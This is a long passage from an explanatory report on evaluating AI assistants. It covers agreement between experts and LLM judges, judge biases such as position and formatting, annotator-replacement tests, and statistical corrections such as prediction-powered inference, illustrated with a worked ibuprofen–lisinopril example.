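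Experts can agree almost perfectly when the questions are factual. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, uses criteria such as whether a calculated value falls within a set tolerance, and its experts agreed 99.8% of the time. Agreement was lower in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), where experts wrote their own rubrics before scoring answers. Fewer than half of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other, though the comparison covered only ten assignments.

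| Test | What experts judged | Experts with each other | Automated grader with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Whether an answer met a criterion | F1 of 0.57–0.73, depending on the theme | F1 of 0.71 |
| GDPval | Which piece of work was better | 71% | 66% |
| EuroExec | Order of six answers | Tau of 0.34–0.43 | Tau of 0.47–0.51 |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Score, using their own rubrics | 46.7% within ten points | 40% within ten points |
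| *MKA* | Whether an answer met a factual criterion | 99.8% | 96.2% |

The F1 figures from Borgohain and Mariathas weight passes and failures equally, and a perfect score is 1. The measures differ too much to compare experts in one row with those in another. Within each row, the automated grader's agreement with the experts comes fairly close to their agreement with each other or exceeds it. This is only weak evidence in the grader's favor where the experts hardly agree.

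A developer could raise agreement by keeping only criteria that are easy to check, but might then stop measuring what matters most to users. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), which tests advice on hospital patients, agreement (kappa) between an LLM judge and clinicians was 0.53 for accuracy and 0.24 for quality of communication. Dropping communication would raise the average, but the developer would then have no information about whether patients can follow the advice.

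### Cost, fatigue and narrow panels

In GDPval, a reviewer's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at median wages. The full design called for nine comparisons of each model on each of 220 tasks. If all 1,980 took that long, testing one model would require about 3,600 hours and $170,000. EuroExec used more than 4,000 hours on six models. Arnal and colleagues point out that adding newer models gets harder as the original experts move on.

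Long sessions also make careful reading harder. In EuroExec, grading six answers to one task took about five hours. Arnal and colleagues shuffled the answers, which keeps fatigue from always affecting the grading of the same model but doesn't reduce the fatigue itself. Husain and Shankar suggest giving reviewers fewer examples so that they can inspect each one properly.

High costs keep panels small, and even a large panel can offer a narrow range of perspectives. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses. The company's network has more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, an average of between four and five per country. Physicians can judge whether advice is medically sound, but they aren't well placed to judge whether a frightened patient will understand it.

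Combining the panel's votes can hide the most useful opinion. Suppose two general practitioners pass the ibuprofen reply and a pharmacist fails it because ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril. The majority vote is a pass, and if the developer keeps only that label, the pharmacist's objection is lost.

### Reference labels and changing criteria

A single expert's verdict is often open to dispute, even when the panel includes no specialist. Patwardhan and colleagues had the comparisons that GPT-5 lost to a person reviewed again, and in about 23% of the new ratings, the reviewer judged GPT-5's work to be better.

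Reference answers can also give people an unfair advantage. In EuroExec, experts' answers met the standard on 92.4% of 33 tasks, while the best model met it on 56.9% of all 413. But each expert answered a task they had written, so they knew the checklist. They had also rewritten the tasks, about 30 times on average, until a smaller model covered no more than 60% of the checklist. The blind rankings are stronger evidence that the experts did better work. In 74% of them, reviewers placed the expert's answer above every model's.

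The standard can also change while people apply it. Shankar (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, calls this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade answers, but grading answers helps them work out what their criteria are. Some criteria depend on the specific answers people see.

Suppose a reviewer passes 50 replies about painkillers, then reads one that doesn't ask what other drugs the user takes. The reviewer realises every reply should ask, and starts failing those that don't. If the first 50 came from the old model and the next 50 from the new one, the new model will look worse even if the two are identical.

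The simplest protection against drift is to revise the criteria during a pilot and then keep them fixed. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* revised ambiguous and overlapping criteria during a pilot and settled the final rubric before the study began. If reviewers discover an important new criterion after that point, they have to apply it to the earlier answers as well. Mixing the old and new models' answers in random order also prevents drift from favouring either model.

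### Reviewers who ask a chatbot

A paid reviewer working at home can paste an answer into a chatbot and submit the chatbot's verdict as their own. The developer then mistakes an automated label for a human one, and the usual agreement figures may not show the error.

Suppose honest reviewers agree with each other 71% of the time and with a certain chatbot 66% of the time, as the experts and the automated grader did in GDPval. Now suppose that each reviewer secretly submits that chatbot's verdict on 30% of answers, chosen at random, and that the chatbot always gives the same verdict on the same answer. For any answer, there are three possibilities:

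- Both reviewers used the chatbot (9% of answers), so they always agree.
- One of them did (42%), so they agree 66% of the time.
- Neither did (49%), so they agree 71% of the time.

Overall agreement between the reviewers is 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.66 + 0.49 × 0.71 ≈ 71.5%, almost the same as before. If the developer uses the same chatbot as its automated grader, however, the grader's agreement with the "human" labels rises from 66% to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.66 ≈ 76%. The developer would conclude that the grader matches the reviewers' labels more often than the reviewers match each other's, and might stop paying for human review.

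Developers can make this harder by supervising some sessions, asking reviewers to explain their verdicts in a live conversation, and including answers that popular chatbots are known to misjudge.

### Is expert judgement a gold standard?

Experts aren't always consistent even with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time. AI models now outscore experts on some of the experts' own tests. On HealthBench Professional, physicians working without AI, but with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7, while ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0.

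Inconsistent judgements can still produce a reliable average. In EuroExec, the ten harshest and the ten most lenient reviewers ranked the models in nearly the same order, and about 150 tasks were enough to establish that order. Averaging largely cancels out random errors, but not errors the reviewers share.

Physicians' judgement is still needed despite their lower score, because they wrote the HealthBench Professional criteria that GPT-5.4 applied. People can often recognise a better answer than the one they would have written, especially when they have a list of what it should contain. OpenAI made both the test and the winning model, so the exact margin deserves some caution. But in a separate comparison of 3,500 responses, a panel of physicians also rated answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant above answers by other physicians.

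When a single answer carries high stakes, reviewers do better to check the evidence than to count votes. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, three of the 14 clinicians had the separate job of checking the evidence for each criterion and whether it applied to the case. A reviewer of the ibuprofen reply could do the equivalent by looking up the interaction in the prescribing information for lisinopril.

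## Language models as judges, and when they can stand in for people

In GDPval, a reviewer's first comparison of professional work on a task cost about $86 in working time. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports that an LLM judge can compare two chatbot answers for about a tenth of a cent. The two tasks aren't equally demanding, but the low price gives developers a strong reason to use an LLM judge wherever its verdicts are good enough. They still need human labels to find out where that is.

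### What a judge receives and returns

A developer can get a single score from an LLM judge by giving it a prompt that contains the user's question, the assistant's answer and the criteria. The model returns a number or a pass-or-fail verdict, often with a short explanation. For the ibuprofen reply, the criterion might be whether the answer warns about lisinopril, and the correct verdict would be "fail". For a comparison, the developer supplies the question and two answers, and the model returns "A", "B" or "tie".

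*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between comparing pairs of answers and scoring each answer separately. Comparisons can show small differences that single scores miss, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six models to 190 for 20. Single scores need only one verdict per answer, but they may shift when the developer changes the judge model.

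A developer can also give the judge a reference answer. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade mathematics with a basic prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve at least some of the problems when asked separately, but the wrong answer in the prompt misled it. Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate conversation and then showing it that solution as a reference reduced them to 3.

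### The 2023 result behind the practice

The same paper made LLM judges popular. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. They gathered about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a person's choice 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

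These figures exclude ties, including every comparison in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. Excluding them removed over a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random verdicts would agree 33% of the time. After a correction for chance like the one in kappa, GPT-4's agreement with people is 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them.

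Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the models, from about 70% for similar models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant. A developer comparing two successive versions of one assistant should expect agreement closer to 70%. Zheng and colleagues also point out that their study was about helpfulness and largely neglected safety.

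### Formatting, length and order

A judge can be wrong because it lacks knowledge of the subject or because something irrelevant changes its verdict. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, call only the second kind a bias. For example, a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error, but one that rejects a false claim until the answer cites an impressive-sounding book is biased.

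Soumik measured three biases in five judges, using pairs of answers that should have been judged ties. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the answer with a given feature, minus the share in which it chose the other answer. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the judge chose the answer with the feature every time.

| Feature | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
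| Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold type) | 0.10 (GPT-4o) | 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Greater length | −0.12 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 0.44 (Llama 3.3) |
| First position | Close to 0 | 0.04 |

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a bias. But two people who looked at 30 of the formatting pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is wide, although the human sample is tiny and the judges are no longer the newest models. The length bias was not simply a reaction to length, because when the longer answer was more complete, all five judges chose it in at least 88% of cases.

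Soumik's test used pairs of identical answers, so it can't support the conclusion that position bias is now negligible, probably because training has improved. Zheng and colleagues found that even 2023 judges always called identical answers a tie. When the answers were only similar, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders just 65% of the time.

In a harder test, Zhou and colleagues took pairs of answers that people had already compared and changed each pair to favour the worse answer, for example by showing it first or improving its formatting. They counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong. Showing the worse answer first overturned 7.9% of correct verdicts by DeepSeek-R1, 25.4% by Kimi K2 and 45.8% by the small model Qwen3-8B. Improving the worse answer's formatting overturned 22.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, and stating in the prompt that most people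 preferred the worse answer overturned 19.5%.

Across all 12 biases tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 10.2% of its correct verdicts to wrong ones. This overstates the bias. Of 4,504 verdicts, 384 went from right to wrong but 291 went from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. Much of the change was therefore inconsistency on close cases. GPT-3.5 was clearly biased, as 1,087 of its verdicts went from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right.

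The usual remedy for position bias is to run the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and count a win only if both verdicts agree. Soumik combined this with explicit criteria and step-by-step reasoning, which raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench by 11.5 percentage points, to 69.5%. The much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% with the same method. Swapping the order doesn't correct for style bias, because each answer keeps its formatting in either position. To address style bias, a developer can convert both answers to plain text before giving them to the judge.

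### What the judge can see

A judge that sees only the answer can't detect some mistakes. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only this cautious reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When Kumar and colleagues added the passages, the judge identified one that gave a price per square foot.

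In one test, three language models judged claims that people had already checked against source texts. The models were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Access to the source made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

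In another of their tests, the judge found 98% as many errors with the most relevant 11% of the source as it did with the full text. Giving the judge a correct sample summary along with a news article removed most of the precision it had gained from the article, although reference answers did help on questions with a single right answer. A plausible reason is that an article can be summarised well in many ways, and the judge penalised summaries for differing from the sample.

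A poorly informed judge can also make an assistant worse. When Kumar and colleagues had an assistant revise its work on the advice of a judge that couldn't see the user's instructions, the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. When they told the assistant to revise without advice, the share rose to 87%. The researchers work at a company, Hosho. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they fixed in advance and then tested met their numerical targets. But the source text was clearly useful to all three judges, and that finding doesn't depend on the predictions.

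A language model judging the ibuprofen reply without the prescribing information for lisinopril has to rely on what it learned in training, as the assistant did.

### The alternative annotator test

Even a well-informed model judge will sometimes disagree with people, who also disagree with each other, so an agreement figure alone isn't enough for a developer to decide whether to use the judge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether the model represents a group of annotators (people who label examples) as well as one of the group's members does.

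Suppose that pharmacists A, B and C each pass or fail the same 100 answers about medicines. The test then works as follows:

1. The model labels the same answers. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 examples.
2. The developer leaves out pharmacist A and treats the labels of B and C as the standard.
3. For each answer, the model's score is the share of B and C who gave the same label as the model. Pharmacist A gets a score in the same way.
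4. The developer counts how often the model scores at least as well as A, and how often A scores at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
5. Because the model is cheaper, the developer subtracts an allowance, written ε, from A's figure. The model beats A if its own figure is still higher by more than chance would explain.
6. The developer repeats this for B and C, with a correction for running several tests at once. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

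Suppose the model and A tie on 84 of 100 answers, the model does better on 9 and A does better on 7. The model then does at least as well as A on 93% of answers, and A does at least as well as the model on 91%. The standard error of the difference is about four percentage points, so the model's two-point lead could easily be luck, and without an allowance it wouldn't win. An allowance of 0.1 lowers A's figure to 81%, so the model leads by 12 points, or three standard errors, and beats A.

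The size of the allowance can decide the result. If the model did better on 6 answers and A on 10, the figures would be 90% and 94%. An allowance of 0.1 would give the model a lead of 6 points, which isn't enough to win, but an allowance of 0.2 would raise the lead to 16 points, and the model would win despite doing worse than A. The developer should choose the allowance before seeing the results.

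Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of human labels. On nine of the sets, at least one model passed with at least one prompt.

### AltRA-Test

The alternative annotator test compares the model with particular people, so each of them has to label many of the same examples. This is often impractical, because the pool of crowd raters keeps changing and many published datasets don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing panels instead of individuals.

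The developer draws a random sample of the examples, allowing repeats, and picks three human labels for each to form a panel. A second panel is identical except that the model's label replaces one of the three, chosen at random. The developer measures agreement within each panel using Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two people. Omar and colleagues repeat the draw 300 times to see how much the result varies.

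The model passes if, in about 95% of the draws, agreement on the panel that includes it is no more than a small margin below agreement on the all-human panel. By default, the margin is a tenth of the all-human panel's disagreement. If that panel's agreement is 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's agreement may be 0.04 lower, or 0.56. If the all-human panel's agreement is 0.90, the mixed panel's may be only 0.01 lower.

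Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can handle every medium, which left 201 pairs of model and dataset. Models passed in 71 of these (35%) with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 (47%) when success with any of up to five prompting methods counted as a pass. The higher figure somewhat overstates how well the models did, because each extra method is another chance to pass by luck.

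Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every judge passed on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on the sets about persuasion, hate speech or loneliness. High agreement among people doesn't guarantee that a model can do the same job. The human annotators on the loneliness set agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of them with a model reduced alpha to 0.61 at best.

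One dataset of photographs had labels from outside the panel, which allowed a check on the test. People's labels were 94% accurate on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

### What a pass leaves open

Most questions about an assistant's answers have no outside labels of that kind. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the model shares with the annotators. The alternative annotator test can't detect them either.

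Suppose that 20 of the 100 answers about medicines recommend ibuprofen to someone on lisinopril, and that all three annotators wrongly pass them. A model that makes the same mistake agrees with all three, so its score doesn't drop. A model that correctly accounts for the interaction marks those 20 answers wrong and scores worse than each annotator on all of them. Even if it matches the annotators on the other 80, it fails the test despite being the better judge.

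The test also becomes unreliable when annotators agree too little. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that labelled at random began to pass once people's agreement fell below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below that threshold.

A model can also pass the test overall while disagreeing with a minority of annotators. On a set of conversations that people had rated for safety, four models passed when the researchers drew panels from all the annotators. The researchers then ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed with Latinx annotators.

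The panels also contain two people for every model label, whereas a developer who switches to automated labels usually removes all the people. Three runs of the same model are likely to repeat the same mistake, while three people who make different mistakes can outvote each other. A pass is therefore better evidence for adding a model to a panel than for replacing the whole panel.

### Predicting users' reactions

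Both tests compare a judge with people who were asked to label answers. Predicting whether an answer satisfied the user who asked for it is a different task. In UXBench, Hong and colleagues gave 26 models 2,000 conversations between users and a Chinese assistant. Half had gone well and half badly, according to the users' reactions. Each model saw the conversation up to the assistant's answer and predicted the user's reaction.

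Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the 26 models, at 75.3%. It recognised 89.1% of the good experiences but only 61.5% of the bad ones. All the models were better at recognising good experiences than bad ones. The gap was largest for DeepSeek V3, which recognised 99.7% of the good experiences and 11.6% of the bad. Offering a "neutral" option made the predictions worse, because many models used it for the difficult bad cases.

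Hong and colleagues suggest that judges are better at noticing factual errors than at noticing what annoyed these users, such as long-winded or insensitive answers. Excessive length was the most common fault in the bad conversations, and three of Soumik's five judges favoured longer answers. Some apparent misses may also be labelling errors, since a user who rephrases a question isn't always dissatisfied.

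Training on user feedback helped somewhat. Hong and colleagues' trained judge scored 77.2% overall and identified 72.4% of the bad experiences, but it identified only 82.1% of the good ones. It may also have learned quirks in how the researchers inferred satisfaction from users' behaviour.

The even split between good and bad conversations makes the task look easier than it would be in a live product. If 100 of 1,000 conversations went badly, a judge as accurate as Claude Opus 4.7 would flag about 62 of them, along with about 98 of the 900 good ones. About six in ten flagged conversations would be false alarms, and the judge would miss about 38 unhappy users.

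### Corrections that a judge overlooks

Users sometimes explain what is wrong with an answer. Liu and colleagues trained models on answers rewritten in response to such complaints, with mixed results. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the complaints do contain useful information, but that LLM judges fail to recognise the improvement.

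They tested this in two ways. In the first, they took answers to 500 difficult questions and had an LLM plant errors in them, making four faulty versions of each. For example, the LLM changed an instruction to delete inactive users from a database into one to delete all users. It also wrote feedback on each error, as a user might. In the second, they used 1,000 real conversations in which users had complained, leaving out complaints that reflected only personal taste.

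Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the faulty answers, once with the feedback and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision dealt with the complaint. It also compared the two revisions, this time without seeing the feedback. The last column below covers only the cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not.

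| Source of the faulty answer | Model that revised it | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted error | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real conversation | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversation | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped both models in both settings, but on real conversations where only one answer was fixed, the judge picked that answer in just 34% to 54% of cases. The remaining cases may include ties as well as choices of the unfixed answer. The judge declared a tie on 35% of all the planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash revised.

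The results for real conversations are less certain than they look, because they depend on the model's own verdicts about which answers had been fixed. When the researchers compared a sample of these verdicts with human ones, agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real conversations. Many of the answers counted as fixed may not have been, and the judge could have been right to reject some of them. The check also favoured revisions made with feedback, because it measured whether they did what the user wanted, even if the user was mistaken.

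The planted errors are therefore stronger evidence. On these too, the judge often failed to prefer the correct answer when Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers. The same model could usually recognise a fix when it saw the feedback (kappa of 0.81). This fits what Kumar and colleagues found about source texts. A developer who wants a judge to compare two corrections should show it the complaint, and then have people check whether the complaint was justified.

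### Judging research proposals

Experts have to rely on experience to judge a research proposal, because no one can look up whether it is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Four researchers from a group of ten scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of colleagues outside their discussion pair 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Afterwards, preferences that researchers were strongly confident in matched 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often one proposal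 could appear. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferences in the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

The 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would probably have scored close to 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did better than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

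Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance at judging proposals.

Baig and colleagues found two weaknesses. Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, which is further evidence that position bias persists. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs that shared a question.

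Expert labels have limits too. A commenter on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers in *TASTE* spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The labels therefore represent quick judgements, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have worked.

### Suitable tasks and shared blind spots

A judge is most useful when the developer can state the criterion precisely and put the necessary evidence in the prompt, as when checking whether an answer mentions a particular drug interaction. Much of HealthBench's automated grading is of this kind, since physicians have already written down what a good answer should contain. Judges are also useful for comparing assistants of clearly different quality, where even GPT-4 in 2023 nearly always agreed with people. They are less reliable when they also have to decide what the standard should be, as in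 comparing two close versions of one assistant, guessing whether a user was satisfied or choosing between research ideas.

The risk is greatest when the judge and the assistant have the same gaps in their knowledge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen3-8B's revisions in which only one had fixed the planted error. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right revision 87.7% of the time when it had fixed the same error without help, but only 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. This suggests that a model is worst at judging the errors it would have made itself, though some of the difference may come from harder questions.

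A judge from another developer may share fewer of the assistant's errors, but models that learned from similar text can share a misconception. Adding more LLM judges doesn't help if they all accept the false claim that ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril. A more direct check is to have a pharmacist write fluent answers that each contain a known mistake, mix them with correct ones, and count how many mistakes the judge finds.

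## Correcting automated labels with a small sample of human labels

Planting known mistakes shows whether a judge misses errors, but not how far its misses have shifted an assistant's overall pass rate. A high agreement figure doesn't show this either. A judge that agrees with experts on 85% of answers overstates the pass rate by 15 percentage points if all its mistakes are bad answers that it passes, and understates it by 15 points if they are all good answers that it fails. Leading models often differ by only two or three points, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that such a judge can only be trusted to rank two models correctly if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

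Researchers often report that an LLM judge agrees closely with a small sample of human labels, then run significance tests on the judge's scores as if people had given them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated this practice and found that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A better use of the human sample is to measure the judge's average error so that the developer can subtract it.

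### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians introduced the main method for this in 2023 and called it prediction-powered inference. An LLM judge labels a large number of answers, N. Experts label a separate random sample of n answers, and the judge labels those too. Counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, the developer calculates:

estimate = judge's average on the N answers + average of (expert label − judge label) on the n answers

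The first term is precise but biased. The second measures the bias, less precisely because n is small.

The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate. Both sets are random draws from the same answers, so the judge's average has the same expected value in each. The formula adds that value once and subtracts it once, which leaves the expected value of the experts' labels. If the judge passed every answer, its labels would contribute 1 − 1 = 0, and the estimate would equal the experts' average.

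The same formula can be rearranged to include a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = experts' average on n + λ × (judge's average on N − judge's average on n)

Setting λ = 1 gives the first formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's labels. A random sample of a few hundred answers may by chance be easier or harder than the rest, and the term in brackets shows whether it was, according to the judge's labels. The term's expected value is zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ.

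### A worked example

Suppose a judge passes 86% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 400 others, the judge passes 85% and experts pass 78%:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 300 | 40 | 340 |
| Judge fails | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 312 | 88 | 400 |

The judge is too lenient by 7 points on the sample, so with λ = 1 the estimate is 86% − 7% = 79%.

The developer compares variances to see how much the judge has helped. With the experts' labels alone, the variance is 0.78 × 0.22 / 400 = 0.000429. With λ = 1, the variance is the sum of two parts. The judge's average on the large set contributes 0.86 × 0.14 / 10,000 = 0.000012. The judge and the experts disagree on 13% of the sample, and their averages differ by 7 points, so the correction contributes (0.13 − 0.07²) / 400 = 0.000313. The total is 0.000325. Without the judge, experts would have to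 label about 400 × 0.000429 / 0.000325 ≈ 530 answers to reach the same precision.

A lower λ gives a more precise estimate. Experts pass 88% of the answers that the judge passes and 20% of those it fails, so a one-point gap in the judge's pass rate predicts a gap of only 0.68 points in the experts'. Because the large set is also a sample, this figure is divided by 1 + n/N = 1.04, which gives the best λ, 0.66. The estimate is then 78% + 0.66 × 1% ≈ 78.7%, and it is about as precise as an estimate from 600 expert labels alone, though it uses only 400.

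| Method | Estimate | Variance (millionths) | 95% interval | Worth in expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 86.0% | 12 | 85.3–86.7% | – |
| Experts alone | 78.0% | 429 | 73.9–82.1% | 400 |
| Both, λ = 1 | 79.0% | 325 | 75.5–82.5% | 530 |
| Both, λ = 0.66 | 78.7% | 286 | 75.3–82.0% | 600 |

The judge alone has by far the narrowest interval, and the interval is in the wrong place.

Labelling more answers automatically would add little, because the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the experts' limits the gain. With an unlimited number of judge labels, the human labels are worth 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as much. Here ρ² is about 0.35, so even with a million judge labels, the 400 human labels would be worth only about 610.

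Agreement is a poor guide to correlation because much of it can be due to chance, which kappa is designed to correct for. A judge that passed answers at random, but at the same rate as the experts, would have zero correlation with their labels and so would save no human labels.

### Correcting with the judge's error rates

An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medicine, where researchers use it to estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect test. It needs two rates from the human sample. Here the judge passes 300 of 312 good answers (q₁ = 0.962) and fails 48 of 88 bad ones (q₀ = 0.545). If θ is the true pass rate, the judge's pass rate p should be q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives:

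θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.86 + 0.545 − 1) / (0.545 + 0.962 − 1) ≈ 0.80

The estimate is reasonable but very imprecise. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.000858, twice the variance of an estimate from the experts' labels alone. The 400 expert labels now give only as much precision as 200 would on their own, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

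The reason is that this correction is the weighted formula above with λ = 1 / (q₀ + q₁ − 1), which here is 1.97, three times the best weight. This λ gives a worse judge more weight. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than this correction in large samples when the human-labelled answers are a random sample.

A maximum-likelihood estimate uses the error rates more efficiently by fitting the pass rate and both error rates to all the data at once. By Chen and colleagues' formula, this brings the worth of the labels back to about 600. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the error rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between groups of answers.

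The simple error-rate correction is better when the human sample has a different mix of good and bad answers from the large set but the judge's error rates still apply. Suppose the true pass rate falls to 60% after the experts have finished labelling. With the same error rates, the judge would pass 75.9%. Subtracting the old 7 points gives 68.9%, while the error-rate formula gives the correct 60%. The formula is also better if experts deliberately labelled 200 good and 200 bad answers. But a developer who can draw a fresh random sample doesn't have to assume the error rates stayed the same.

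### Savings on real data

In practice the savings are useful but moderate. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) presents GLIDE, a software library for these methods, and tests it on 568 conversations in which experts had judged whether an AI assistant's behaviour posed a security risk. Experts found a risk in 52.5% of the conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 65.5%. The correlation between the two sets of judgements was 0.59, almost the same as in the worked example.

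The researchers then hid all but 100 of the expert labels and estimated the risk rate from those labels and the judge's verdicts, repeating this 1,000 times. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. They were 16–20% narrower than intervals from the 100 labels alone, which is the precision expected from 143 to 157 expert labels without the judge. Intervals from the judge's verdicts alone usually missed the true rate.

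Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) found the same pattern in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, which compared pairs of machine translation systems. Intervals meant to contain the true difference 95% of the time did so only about 30% of the time when they were computed from an LLM-based score alone. After correction, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

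Gao and colleagues also express the gain as the share of human labels that a developer can save, which is about ρ² when there are many automated labels. In the worked example, about 260 expert labels with the judge would match 400 without it. For a comparison of two systems, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their human scores and the differences in their automated scores.

Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using for this purpose if ρ² is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judges in the worked example and in the GLIDE test fall in between, at about 0.35. A saving of a third probably justifies the extra work when labels are expensive, as in GDPval, where an expert needs an hour or more for each judgement.

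The human sample also has to be large enough for the usual formulas to hold. Merad and colleagues recommend using at least 50 labels, or methods that resample the data if the set is smaller. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 labels. In Gao and colleagues' simulations with few labels, the standard significance test for corrected scores produced too many false positives.

Developers comparing two versions of an assistant should give both the same prompts, so that an unusually hard prompt affects both scores. In the translation data, using different prompts for each system increased the variance of the corrected estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

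Repeated checks need a further adjustment. If a developer computes a new 95% interval every week and investigates whenever it crosses a threshold, a false alarm becomes almost certain in the long run. GLIDE can use wider limits that keep the overall risk of a false alarm at a chosen level, however many weeks pass. With these limits, a decline that follows a long stable period takes longer to detect, because they track an average over the whole history and a recent decline changes that average little at first.

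### When earlier votes determine what people see next

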